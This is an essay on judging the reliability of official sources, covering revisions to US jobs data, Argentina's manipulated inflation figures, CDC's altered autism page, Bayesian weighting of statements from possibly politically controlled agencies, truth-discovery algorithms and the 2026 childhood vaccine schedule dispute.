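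Large revisions to job figures follow from how BLS collects data, though they can look suspicious. BLS surveys a sample of employers each month, publishes an early estimate, and revises it as more replies arrive. Once a year it also checks the total against tax records that nearly all employers must file with state agencies. One of Trump's examples was a downward correction of 818,000 jobs from this annual check. BLS announced it in August 2024, before the election, so it is unlikely to have been meant to help Harris.

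According to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025), the BLS commissioner has no role in producing the job estimates and sees them only shortly before their release. Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, write that the administration has never presented evidence of manipulation. Groshen is a former BLS commissioner and not a neutral party, but Brett Matsumoto, Trump's own nominee for the job, who was then working at the White House, told senators in June 2026 that he did not believe anyone had fabricated the data (Reuters, in the Miami Herald, 2026).

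Later checks suggest that the July report was slightly too optimistic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (February 2026) shows a gain of 64,000 jobs for July 2025 and a loss of 20,000 for June. BLS also cut its estimate of 2025 job growth from 584,000 to 181,000 after the annual check against tax records. The earlier figures therefore made job growth look stronger than it was under the president who complained about them.

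Still, the BLS jobs estimate for March 2025 was 0.5% too high before seasonal adjustment, compared with an average error of 0.2% over the previous ten years. A model that reported an early jobs figure without mentioning likely revisions would have misled its users, even though nobody had falsified anything.

The first evidence on whether the dismissal affected later figures comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026), which puts the jobs estimate for March 2026 only 79,000, or 0.1%, above the tax-based count. Errors for single industries were larger, with retail jobs 1% too high and transportation and warehousing jobs 2% too low. BLS compiles both counts, so the check is less independent than Cavallo's supermarket prices. But state agencies collect the tax records, and anyone hiding a false total would have to alter those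 as well. The check can't show how BLS will perform under Matsumoto, who became commissioner on 11 August 2026.

Punishing officials for an unwelcome figure suggests, if anything, that they had not adjusted it to please their leaders. In an extreme case cited by the Becker Friedman Institute, the Soviet Union executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because of the results. The next figure is at greater risk of distortion, because the officials' successors know what happened to them.

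Statistics can also get worse without anyone falsifying them. Heckman (2026), in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*, reports that cuts have hit BLS and the Census Bureau hard and that replacing the lost expertise will take time. BLS collected no household data for October 2025 because the federal government had shut down. Problems like these call for wider margins of error, whereas political manipulation would push the figures in a particular direction.

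### How far doubt should spread

A proven distortion in one figure is a reason to doubt others that depend on it. INDEC used the cost of its food basket to count the poor, so the false prices also produced false poverty rates. When Cavallo substituted online prices, the estimated extreme poverty rate rose from 2.5% to 6.69% of the population.

Other figures from the same government may be much less distorted. Argentina's GDP deflator, the price measure economists use to remove inflation from growth figures, moved closely with the CPI until 2006. From 2007 it rose significantly faster than the CPI, though still more slowly than online prices. Cavallo's explanation is that the media and the public rarely follow the deflator, so admitting higher inflation there did the government little harm. If the deflator had risen as slowly as the CPI, the official growth rate would have exceeded 10% for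 several years, which would not have been credible.

A single reliability score for each government would miss these differences. A model that gave Venezuela a low score because of how its leaders treated courts and the press would have rejected inflation figures that matched supermarket prices. Argentina's statistics before 2007 would have justified a high score, and the model would then have accepted an inflation rate less than half the true one. In the United States, a score low enough to make the model distrust the CDC's autism page would also make it reject the jobs figures, which have been consistent with tax records.

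It makes sense to keep a separate record of distortion for each series, period and kind of user question. The record for Argentina's CPI could show that its level was far too low from 2007 to 2015, though its broad direction was usually right. These estimates can then help a model calculate how much weight to give a new statement.

But good measurements often arrive late. Cavallo's paper appeared six years after the takeover of INDEC, and until then a model would have had to judge mainly from what the government had done to the agency. Argentina's government took over the institute and removed the people who calculated the index, which gave political leaders direct control of the numbers. Trump removed a commissioner who did not calculate the jobs figures and left the career staff who did. Argentina's actions therefore justified much stronger doubt, even before anyone had measured prices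 independently.

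## Calculating how much a source's statement should count

Doubts about an agency are more useful if a reader can turn them into a weight for its next statement. That weight depends on how much more likely the agency is to make the statement if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a weather service forecasts rain before 80% of wet days and 20% of dry days. A rain forecast is then four times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one, so its likelihood ratio is four.

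Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, is simplest in odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

If it rains on one day in five, the odds of rain before the forecast are 1 to 4. Multiplying them by the forecast's ratio of 4 makes them even, or a 50% chance of rain. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 would lower them.

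The starting probability of a claim, or prior, matters as much as the source. Suppose a claim has a prior of 1%, and an agency whose staff follow the evidence asserts claims of this kind 90% of the time when they are true and 5% of the time when they are false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18, so the agency's assertion raises the odds from 1:99 to 18:99, a probability of about 15%. Among 10,000 such claims, the agency would assert 90 of the 100 true ones, but also 495 of the 9,900 false ones. An unlikely claim therefore remains unlikely even after a good agency asserts it, unless the agency also publishes evidence that readers can weigh separately.

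### An agency that may be under political control

Now let *c* be the probability that political leaders decide what the agency publishes on the subject. Suppose that an agency under their control asserts the claim 95% of the time, whether or not it is true. A reader who doesn't know whether the agency is honest or controlled has to average the two possibilities:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − *c*) × 0.9 + *c* × 0.95] ÷ [(1 − *c*) × 0.05 + *c* × 0.95]

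For the claim with a 1% prior, the results are:

| Probability of control before the assertion | Likelihood ratio of the assertion | Probability that the claim is true | Probability of control after the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | 15.4% | 0% |
| 10% | 6.5 | 6.1% | 64% |
| 50% | 1.85 | 1.8% | 94% |
| 90% | 1.10 | 1.1% | 99% |

Even a 5% chance of control nearly halves the ratio, from 18 to 9.5, because an honest agency asserts false claims so rarely that control would account for half of the false assertions a reader could expect. Expertise can't make up for this. Even if an honest agency never made a mistake, the ratio could not rise much above 1 ÷ *c*, so a 10% chance of control limits it to about 10.

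The calculation adapts a model that the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published in 2003. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, explain that a source in that model is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, whose reports have no connection with the truth. If *r* is the probability that the source is reliable and *a* is how often a randomiser asserts the claim, then:

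likelihood ratio = [*r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*] ÷ [(1 − *r*) × *a*]

Bovens and Hartmann usually set *a* at 0.5, like a coin toss. With *r* also at 0.5, an assertion has a ratio of 3. Raising *a* to 0.95, to represent leaders who want the claim published, lowers the ratio to 2.05. Allowing for honest mistakes lowers it further to the 1.85 in the table.

Merdes and colleagues compare this with a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which a source can also be a systematic liar whose statements are usually false. That model doesn't fit most political control, because leaders want a particular statement published whether or not it is true. A controlled agency's assertion therefore deserves almost no weight, but it isn't evidence for the opposite. A reader who always believed the opposite of what a distrusted agency published would depend on the agency just as much as a reader who believed everything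 it published.

Evidence that leaders had to overrule their staff to issue a statement counts against the claim, because people who knew the subject would not have made the statement themselves. The staff's disagreement has its own likelihood ratio.

The last column of the table shows that an assertion is also evidence about the agency. An honest agency would assert a claim with a 1% prior less than 6% of the time, and a controlled one would do so 95% of the time. At *c* = 0.5, the assertion therefore raises the probability of control to about 94%. If the claim had a prior of 50%, an honest agency would assert it much more often, and the probability of control would rise only to 67%.

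A reader can use the 94% when judging the agency's next statement on the same subject, but should not use it to judge the first one again, because the ratio of 1.85 already accounts for possible political control. If the agency asserts the claim twice, multiplying 1.85 by itself gives 3.4, which is too high because an agency under political control the first time is still under control the second time. Accounting for this gives only 1.9, even if an honest agency would check the claim again from scratch.

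This reasoning can also mislead. An honest agency that announces a surprising discovery will look controlled to anyone who thought the discovery improbable. If the agency publishes its data, readers should use the data to raise their estimate of the claim's probability before judging the agency.

### Statements against interest

Suppose the agency with *c* = 0.5 denies the claim instead. If the claim is true, an honest agency denies it 10% of the time and a controlled one 5%, for an average of 7.5%. If the claim is false, the figures are 95% and 5%, for an average of 50%. The denial therefore counts 6.7 to 1 against the claim, compared with 9.5 to 1 if the agency were certainly honest.

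Suspecting that an agency is controlled therefore removes nearly all the value of an assertion but leaves most of the value of a denial. Controlled agencies seldom deny what their leaders want people to believe, so a denial probably came from an honest agency. In this example, the denial lowers the probability that the agency is controlled from 50% to 5%. Such a denial is a statement against interest, meaning one that harms the political or other interests of the body that makes it. One example is the weak jobs figures that led President Trump to fire the labor statistics commissioner in August 2025.

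To recognise a statement against interest, a reader has to know the source's interests, which can be hard to identify. A health agency that reports a serious outbreak may embarrass the government but may also strengthen its own case for a larger budget. The heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" stayed on CDC's disputed page because of a bargain with a senator, so its survival adds no evidence for the claim, even though it looks like an admission that the health secretary would have preferred to avoid.

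Leaders may also let an agency make some unwelcome statements so that it looks independent. If a controlled agency denied the claim 20% of the time rather than 5%, its denial would count against the claim by only 3.8 to 1.

Political scientists and economists have studied the same problem as one of choosing advisers. In a 1985 paper in *The Journal of Politics*, Randall Calvert modeled a decision maker who receives imperfect advice and found that consulting a biased adviser can be rational even when biased advice is no easier to get than neutral advice. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the model to foreign policy and argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that neutral advice cannot.

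In an invented example, a neutral adviser warns against 90% of bad plans and 10% of good ones, so a warning is 9 times as likely for a bad plan as for a good one. An enthusiast warns against only 30% of bad plans and 1% of good ones, which makes a warning 30 times as likely for a bad plan. The enthusiast's approval, however, is only 1.4 times as likely for a good plan as for a bad one. For the enthusiast's warnings to count for more than the neutral adviser's, the enthusiast must examine the evidence and object only when the problem is obvious. The controlled agency in the earlier example ignores the evidence, so its denials never count for more than an honest agency's.

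Voters appear to make this kind of allowance for bias. *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) found that newspaper endorsements of presidential candidates had less influence when they matched the paper's political leaning. In the 2000 election, surprising endorsements by the Chicago Sun-Times and the Denver Post each persuaded about 3% of their readers to switch candidates, while predictable endorsements by the New York Times and the Dallas Morning News persuaded less than 1% (Brown University, 2011).

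People still seem to give surprising statements too little weight. Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, asked 201 people to guess the colour of a ball after consulting one of two experts. The "Blue" expert either knew the colour and reported it truthfully, or knew nothing and always answered "blue". A "red" answer from this expert meant the ball had to be red, but participants followed it only 83% of the time. They also reacted too strongly when an expert's answer matched the expert's bias.

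Leaders have more room to distort official numbers than yes-or-no claims. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that when a reader knows the sender's bias, a sender who knows the true value of something can credibly reveal only which of several ranges it is in.

Suppose that inflation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 20%, and that a ministry wants people to act as though it were two points lower than it is. If the harm from an error is proportional to the square of its size, the ministry can credibly communicate only whether inflation is below or above 14%. People who hear "below" will assume 7%, the middle of that range, and people who hear "above" will assume 17%. When inflation is exactly 14%, the ministry wants people to assume 12%, which is halfway between 7% and 17%, so it is indifferent between the two messages. It prefers "below" at any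 lower rate and "above" at any higher rate, so it has no reason to lie. If the ministry wanted people to assume a rate at least five points too low, they could learn nothing from it.

Crawford and Sobel also found that messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. Multiplying Argentina's official inflation rate by three would have roughly matched the rise in supermarket prices, but their model helps explain why readers could not have relied on this indefinitely. Once officials expected this correction, they would have had a reason to publish an even lower rate.

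### When one agency contradicts itself

In the original Bovens–Hartmann model, reliable sources never err, so a source that both asserts and denies a claim cannot be reliable. Merdes and colleagues point out that the source's reliability then falls to zero and the reader returns to their prior belief about the claim. A chatbot that reasoned this way about vaccines and autism would conclude that the CDC's statements cancel each other and that nothing the agency has published helps.

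This would be reasonable if the same process had produced both statements. When an office contradicts itself without new evidence, neither statement is good evidence. But CDC's experts reviewed earlier changes to its autism page, whereas political appointees devised the current text, according to officials at the agency. The two versions are therefore better treated as reports from different sources, even though both appeared on CDC's website.

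Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of political control was 5% for the version the experts reviewed and is 90% for the current one, with the same error rates as before. The earlier version's denial of a link counts 9.3 to 1 against the claim, and the current version's assertion of one counts 1.10 to 1 in favour. Together they count about 8.4 to 1 against it. The CDC's current text is closer to "not ruled out" than to a plain assertion, so it should count for even less.

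Treating both statements as coming from one source can give an absurd result. If a single agency with *c* = 0.5 made both, the formula would count the pair 1.4 to 1 in favour of the claim, only because an honest agency in the example misses true claims more often than it endorses false ones.

Many computer systems handle a source that contradicts itself by ignoring one of its statements. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) reports that most methods for resolving conflicts between sources assume that each source makes at most one statement about each subject. If a source has made several, a system can keep the most recent. This works well when an agency has corrected a mistake or learned something new. But for CDC's autism page, it would keep the politically imposed text and discard the text that experts had reviewed. The newer statement should replace the older one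 only if a comparable process produced it.

A reader could abuse this method by attributing every statement they dislike to a political process. Two statements should therefore get different values of *c* only when evidence other than their conclusions supports it, such as a record of who ordered a change or which experts reviewed it.

Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that the errors in the two processes are independent. If the experts and the appointees had both relied on the same faulty dataset, the older statement should count for less than this calculation implies.

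### Several reports with one origin

News outlets repeat agencies' claims, so a search may return an agency's page along with five articles that quote it. Suppose the agency's assertion has a likelihood ratio of 3. A system that treats all six pages as independent reports, each with that ratio, will multiply the odds by 3⁶, or 729, which raises a claim with a prior probability of 1% to 88%. If the outlets only quoted the agency, the system should multiply the odds by 3 just once, which gives a probability of 2.9%.

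This error comes from source dependence, which occurs when several sources repeat one original, so their agreement adds little evidence. The five articles are good evidence that the agency made the statement, but they are not evidence that it is true, because the outlets would have quoted it either way.

An outlet that checks the claim does add evidence. Suppose each outlet would always run the story if the claim were true, but would discover the problem and drop the story a third of the time if it were false. Given that the agency has already made the statement, each article then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Five outlets that checked separately would raise the probability from 2.9% to 19%. If all five had called the same outside expert, their checks would count as little more than one.

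Agreement among sources that rely on the same evidence should also count for less when they are on the better-supported side. Medical societies that reject a link between vaccines and autism have mostly read the same studies, so a model should not count each society's statement as a new finding. The studies are more independent of one another because researchers in several countries followed different children, but their methods could still share a weakness.

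People can take account of sources' shared origins when they know about them. In an experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, participants trusted a source less after it supported an unlikely claim. Their trust rose when other sources agreed with it, then fell again when they learned that the sources shared a background. On the web, shared origins are often hidden because an article may repeat an agency's figure without naming the agency.

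### Truth-discovery algorithms

A system that has thousands of pages but little information about who wrote them can try to infer reliability from patterns of agreement, which computer scientists call truth discovery. These methods assume that a source is reliable if it often states true facts, and that a fact is probably true if reliable sources state it. Because each judgment depends on the other, an algorithm starts with rough guesses, estimates the facts from the sources, then estimates the sources' reliability from the facts, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

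TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu published in 2007, is an early example. It starts by giving every website the same trust score, such as 0.9. It then calculates a confidence for each claimed fact:

confidence = 1 − the product of (1 − trust) for all the websites that state the fact

If two websites with trust scores of 0.9 state the same fact, the confidence in that fact is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. The algorithm adjusts this figure for similar claims. In an example from Li and colleagues, evidence that a patient is 175 cm tall also makes 176 cm more credible than 185 cm. TruthFinder then sets each website's trust to the average confidence of the facts it states, and begins the next round with those scores.

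The formula treats websites as independent, so six websites that copied the same press release would bring the confidence to 0.999999. TruthFinder includes a damping factor that lowers such scores, but it applies to every website and doesn't identify which ones copied.

*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) looks directly for sources that copy from others. It relies on the principle that independent sources often agree on the truth but seldom make the same mistake, because there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose two websites are each right 60% of the time and every question has ten possible wrong answers. If the sites are independent, the chance that they give the same wrong answer is 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 10, or 1.6%. If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, the chance rises to 32%. Each shared mistake therefore favours copying by about 20 to 1, whereas each shared correct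 answer favours it by only 1.5 to 1.

Their algorithm starts by assuming that all sources are equally accurate. In each round, it estimates which sources copy from which, recalculates the probability of each answer while discounting copied votes, and then updates its estimate of each source's accuracy. With an 80% copying rate, a site that certainly copies from one other site keeps a fifth of its normal weight, and a site linked to two earlier ones keeps a twenty-fifth. If an agency and the five outlets quoting it were all linked, the six would count as about 1.25 reports. They would raise the claim with a 1% prior to 3.8%, close to the 2.9% it reaches with a single report.

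Dong and colleagues tested the method on 877 online bookshops that often disagreed about who had written a book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Simple majority voting found the correct list of authors for 71% of them. Taking the bookshops' accuracy into account raised this to 79%, detecting copying raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. Majority voting among only the ten most-copied bookshops was right for 58%, so a source that many others repeat is not necessarily accurate.

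Google researchers Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues extended the idea to the wider web in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). They used 16 programs to extract simple facts, such as a person's nationality, from more than two billion pages. These programs often misread a page, so the method first estimates whether the page states the fact. It then estimates whether the fact is true and how accurate the page is, and repeats the cycle. The researchers used 2.8 billion extracted facts to score the accuracy of 119 million pages.

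The accuracy scores had little relation to PageRank, Google's measure of a page's prominence based on links from other pages. The researchers examined 100 websites with high accuracy scores and judged 85 of them trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip websites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

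With enough data, the method can also score parts of a website separately, depending on the kind of fact. CDC's measles counts and its statements about autism could then get separate scores. But the method was designed for facts that fit a simple pattern, and CDC's statement that a conclusion is "not an evidence-based claim" doesn't.

All these algorithms judge a source's accuracy largely by its agreement with other sources, so they can fail when most sources share an error. Li and colleagues note that most methods begin with equal weights and may therefore follow the majority, which can be wrong. In one task they cite, 62% of the correct answers came from only one or two of the 18 systems.

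Suppose an algorithm compares three kinds of reports on Argentina's inflation in 2010: the official rate, a dozen news sites that repeat it, and Cavallo's much higher rate from supermarket prices. In the first round, the algorithm accepts the official rate because most sources report it. It then raises its accuracy estimates for the statistics institute and the news sites and lowers its estimate for Cavallo, so his figures count for even less in the next round. Searching for shared mistakes may not reveal the copying, because the algorithm now treats the shared figure as correct. Dong and colleagues try to prevent this by looking for copying starting in the first round, before a much-repeated source can dominate. That helps less if the news sites also publish plenty of accurate information of their own.

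Developers can reduce the problem by supplying some known answers. In the Google study, the main method's error fell by roughly half when the initial accuracy scores were set using facts from Freebase, a public database. The known answers have to come from outside the dispute, however. If developers had used Argentina's official inflation rates, the algorithm would have given low accuracy scores to everyone who measured prices correctly.

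Most methods in the survey by Li and colleagues also assume that a source is equally likely to be right about everything, so they could give an agency a high score for thousands of routine facts and apply that score to the one claim its leaders imposed.

### How much the guesses matter

Nobody can look up the probability that political leaders control a web page, so it has to be guessed. The error rates in the examples are also guesses, and a critic could fairly object that the formula makes opinions look like measurements.

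Readers can't always learn how reliable an agency is from its statements. Merdes and colleagues simulated readers who each received ten reports from a source of unknown reliability. Some revised their trust after every report, while others kept it fixed at about two thirds. When the readers had no prior information about the claim, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Neither group could recognise a source that was usually wrong, because consistent false reports looked just like true ones. Readers who knew how often claims of that kind were true did somewhat better with bad sources, but still made large errors.

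A better way to estimate reliability is to compare a source's past statements with outcomes, as researchers do with pregnancy tests. Cavallo did this for official inflation figures, using supermarket prices. The health secretary's statement that he ordered the change to the autism page is strong evidence about *c*, though it doesn't give an exact value. The prior also needs a basis, such as the earlier studies, and that evidence must not be counted again later as if it were new.

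When a number is uncertain, a reader or a program can try a range of values and see whether the conclusion changes. For the claim with a 1% prior, every possible value of *c* leaves the probability below 16%, so two people should both consider the claim unlikely even if they disagree completely about the agency's honesty.

With a prior of 30%, the same assertion raises the probability to 89% if the agency is certainly honest, 44% if *c* is 0.5, and 32% if *c* is 0.9. The result depends on a guess about politics, so readers who choose different values of *c* will disagree even if they reason correctly. A model shouldn't present any one of these figures as the answer, and should look for evidence whose value doesn't depend on *c*, such as an independent measurement.

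Trying different values also shows which uncertainty is worth reducing. If the agency is certain to be honest, lowering its rate of false assertions from 5% to 1% raises the likelihood ratio from 18 to 90. At *c* = 0.5, the same improvement raises it only from 1.85 to 1.93. Once political control is a serious possibility, finding out who wrote the page is much more useful than measuring how careful the staff are.

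Someone who wants a particular answer can still choose a convenient range for *c*. It helps to set the range before seeing the conclusion and to use the same one for any government with a similar record of interference. A range also won't show whether the reports were wrongly assumed to be independent. In the example of the agency and five outlets, whether the outlets checked the claim or merely copied it matters more than the exact ratio. Lowering each ratio from 3 to 2 reduces the probability from 88% to 39% if the system counts six reports, and from 2.9% to 2.0% if it counts one.

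## Which kind of source can settle which kind of question

How much weight an agency's statement deserves also depends on the question. When CDC announces that it recommends a vaccine, the announcement normally settles whether it does, because publishing a recommendation is how the agency makes one. Whether vaccines cause autism doesn't depend on what CDC publishes, so its statements can't settle that question in the same way. A system that always ranked CDC above medical journals, or always below them, would weigh the sources wrongly on one of these two questions.

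No fixed ranking of government, science and journalism works for every question. An agency can settle what it currently recommends or what one of its rules requires, but its position alone can't settle whether a substance causes a disease. Researchers can often answer that, but a medical journal isn't a good source for a filing deadline. Neither an agency nor a journal is likely to reveal who rewrote a web page, but a reporter might.

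| Question | Source to prefer | What would overturn it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the current rule or recommendation? | The body with the legal power to make it | A court order, a repeal, or a later valid version | Which vaccines does CDC recommend for a two-month-old? |
| How many are there? | The agency that collects the data | An independent measurement with an unusually large gap, or evidence that officials altered the count | How many measles cases have states confirmed this year? |
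| Does one thing cause another? | Systematic reviews and large, well-designed studies | Better studies, or a flaw that the earlier ones share | Does the MMR vaccine cause autism? |
| Who ordered a change? | Internal documents, testimony, or news reports with separate sources | A document or admission that contradicts them | Who rewrote CDC's autism page? |
| What policy is best? | None alone: studies for the consequences, then an open argument about priorities | New evidence on the consequences, or different priorities | Should every healthy toddler get a COVID-19 vaccine? |

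These are defaults, and they can fail. Argentina's statistics institute was the obvious source for the country's inflation rate until the government took it over.

People also ask several of these questions at once. A parent who types "Does my baby need the hepatitis B vaccine?" may want to know what CDC recommends, how dangerous the disease is, and whether a small risk of infection justifies an injection. A model that answers only with CDC's recommendation treats the agency as the authority on all three.

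A fixed order of sources has the advantage of being hard to manipulate. If the preferred source depends on the question, someone who dislikes a recommendation can call it a causal claim and look for a study that better suits their view. A system can limit this by classifying the question before it retrieves any answers.

### The rival vaccine schedules of 2026

In 2026 it became hard to tell from official documents even what CDC recommended for children. The agency's childhood schedule lists the vaccines it recommends at each age, and it influences insurance coverage and school requirements. On 5 January, CDC cut the number of routinely recommended vaccines from 17 to 11. *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026) lists the six it removed: COVID-19, seasonal flu, hepatitis A, hepatitis B, rotavirus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). CDC still recommended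 these for children at high risk, and parents of other children could choose them after talking to a doctor.

CDC made the cut at Kennedy's direction, after a presidential memorandum, without consulting the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the outside panel that normally advises it on vaccines. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), a professional society of children's doctors, and other medical groups were already suing the government over its vaccine policy. Their suit relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026).

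On 16 March, Judge Brian Murphy blocked the new schedule. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that he also set aside votes ACIP had taken since Kennedy replaced all 17 of its members, and barred 13 of the new appointees from serving. The government appealed only the ban on the appointees. At a hearing on 6 October, the chief judge of the appeals court said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed the ban. Winning that appeal would not bring back the January schedule, but a restored committee could recommend similar cuts through the normal procedure.

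The correct answer to "What does CDC recommend?" therefore changed twice in ten weeks. In August, Mosbergen reported that the July 2025 schedule was in effect again. That schedule recommends routine vaccines against 16 diseases and lets families and their doctors decide whether to vaccinate healthy children against COVID-19.

Two newer official documents contradict this. CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment* reports that on 29 May President Trump told CDC to follow an assessment that calls for fewer childhood vaccines. When he signed an order on 10 August, he announced what he called the country's "gold-standard childhood vaccination recommendations". Dorit Reiss, a law professor, told Mosbergen that executive orders can instruct agencies but are not laws, and that federal vaccine recommendations come from a separate legal process. A system that preferred the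 most recent official document, or the one from the highest office, would give parents the wrong schedule.

Murphy's ruling settled a point of procedure, at least for now. It does not show whether a healthy baby needs a rotavirus vaccine, and a ruling for the government would not have shown that either. A federal judge in California has also let a group of states continue their own challenge to the cuts, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*.

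The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) publishes a rival schedule, which it says rests on continuing review of the latest scientific data (*All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule*, 2026). From January to March, the two bodies disagreed about all six vaccines. Since the ruling, they have continued to disagree about the COVID-19 vaccine, which the AAP recommends for all children aged 6 to 23 months.

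That disagreement is partly about facts and partly about priorities. Studies can estimate how many hospital admissions the vaccine prevents at that age, but they can't determine how many would justify recommending it to everyone. Britain's vaccine advisers, who had no part in the American dispute, don't recommend it routinely for healthy toddlers.

Some organisations had already told people to replace CDC altogether as a source. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Where to find accurate vaccine information amidst the CDC’s ongoing collapse* (2025) described "an inability to trust any vaccine or other medical information" from the agency. After the change to the autism page, ASAN (2025), an advocacy group run by autistic people, recommended the AAP and several other bodies instead.

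This is sensible advice for a parent with a question about vaccine safety, but it doesn't work for every question. The AAP can't decide what the federal schedule contains, and it doesn't run the national system that counts measles cases. Maureen Durkin, an autism researcher, told The Transmitter that insurance coverage increasingly follows the recommendations of professional societies, but only a family's own insurer can confirm what it will pay for.

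### Ranking the scientific sources

A systematic review is the usual starting point for a causal question. Researchers search for every study that meets criteria they set in advance, judge the quality of each and often pool the results. Consensus reports, in which a committee of experts interprets the evidence, come next, followed by the positions of professional societies, which turn evidence into advice for their members. A single study normally comes last, because chance or one bad decision can produce its result.

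A systematic review can mislead because it inherits the faults of the studies in it. In *Bounded Distrust*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives the example of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that some doctors promoted for COVID-19. Mechanically pooling the trials suggested that the drug worked, but experts who judged the trials one by one concluded that it did not. One of the influential trials appeared to contain fabricated data, which averaging cannot correct.

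Who paid for a study also matters. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed comparisons of drug and device studies with different sponsors, and found that studies funded by manufacturers were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions. A company can get a good result without faking data, for example by testing its drug against a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished.

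How far a consensus report can be trusted depends on who chose the committee and who set its question. The US Department of Energy's 2025 climate report looked like a consensus report, but the energy secretary had picked its five authors for their shared doubts about mainstream climate science. Even a well-chosen committee works slowly and may agree on vague wording to avoid a public split.

Professional societies also have interests. Paediatricians earn fees for giving vaccines, vaccine makers are among the AAP's donors, and the AAP is suing the government over the schedule. The AAP also simplifies the evidence. CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* quotes Susan Kressly, then the AAP's president, as saying, "There's no link between vaccines and autism." That is a fair summary for parents, but it's firmer than the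 2012 Institute of Medicine report, which found too little evidence to decide whether the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough causes autism.

The AAP has also been wrong. In 2000 it advised parents not to give peanuts to babies at high risk of allergies until the age of three, and it withdrew the advice in 2008. In 2015, a British trial of 640 high-risk babies found that about 17% of those who avoided peanuts were allergic to them by age five, compared with 3% of those who ate them regularly. This one good randomised trial deserved more weight than the old guideline, which had rested on little evidence. Similarly, the large Danish study of the MMR vaccine is more informative than a review of a dozen small studies.

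Politics can affect which studies exist. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a Swedish case in which researchers faced misconduct complaints after finding that immigrants were overrepresented in some crimes. Alexander thinks the complaints were probably technically valid, since the researchers had not asked permission to use the data, but he doubts that anyone would have pursued them if the researchers had found the opposite. If he is right, the published research on a sensitive subject could lean to one side even if every paper is accurate. A model should be careful about treating a lack of studies as evidence that there was nothing to find.

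### What journalists are good at

Journalists often have the best evidence of who wrote or changed a document, when and why. Agencies seldom publish this information, and researchers who study a disease have no special way of finding it out. Reporters can interview the people involved, including the person responsible, and obtain emails. Almost everything the public knows about who ordered the change to CDC's autism page came through the press.

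In such reports, a document or an on-the-record admission, like Kennedy's, is stronger evidence than the word of an unnamed official. The wording can also become more or less certain as others repeat a story. i-Base (2025), a British charity that publishes information about HIV treatment, wrote that the edit happened "apparently without the knowledge of CDC staff". Your Local Epidemiologist, a public health newsletter, reported without that qualification that the health department had forced the agency to publish false claims. If both accounts go back to the same few officials, a reader should count them as roughly one source.

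Reporters are less reliable on the science itself, where they often depend on a press release. Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases about health research from leading British universities with the studies they described and the news stories that followed. A third of the releases exaggerated a causal claim. When a release did so, 81% of the stories exaggerated too, compared with 18% when it didn't. A newspaper's claim that a food causes cancer is therefore about as reliable as the study behind it, or less reliable if the story exaggerates.

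Reporting on where a study's data came from can also bear on a scientific question. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper on the MMR vaccine described 12 children. The journalist Brian Deer compared the paper with the children's medical records and found that they did not match. That was enough to destroy the paper's value as evidence, even though Deer hadn't studied whether vaccines cause autism.

### Grading the source and the information separately

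Good sources sometimes pass on bad information, so during the Second World War the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed a system for grading the two separately. NATO still uses it. The source gets a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if nobody can judge it yet. The information gets a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if its truth can't be judged. An implausible claim from an agency with a good record would get a code such as B5.

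Keeping the grades separate stops a good reputation from making a bad claim look better. It also keeps an analyst from counting the source twice, by raising the number because the source is an A and later giving extra weight to the A. The number should describe how probable the claim looks from other evidence, and the letter should describe how much the source's word changes that probability.

The definitions of the grades don't help much. In the US Army manual that *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces, sources graded C and D have both "provided valid information in the past" and differ only in whether the analyst has "doubts" or "significant doubts". Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production*, argued that such scales hide analysts' subjective judgments rather than guiding them. They proposed replacing the scales with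 flexible guidelines that account for context.

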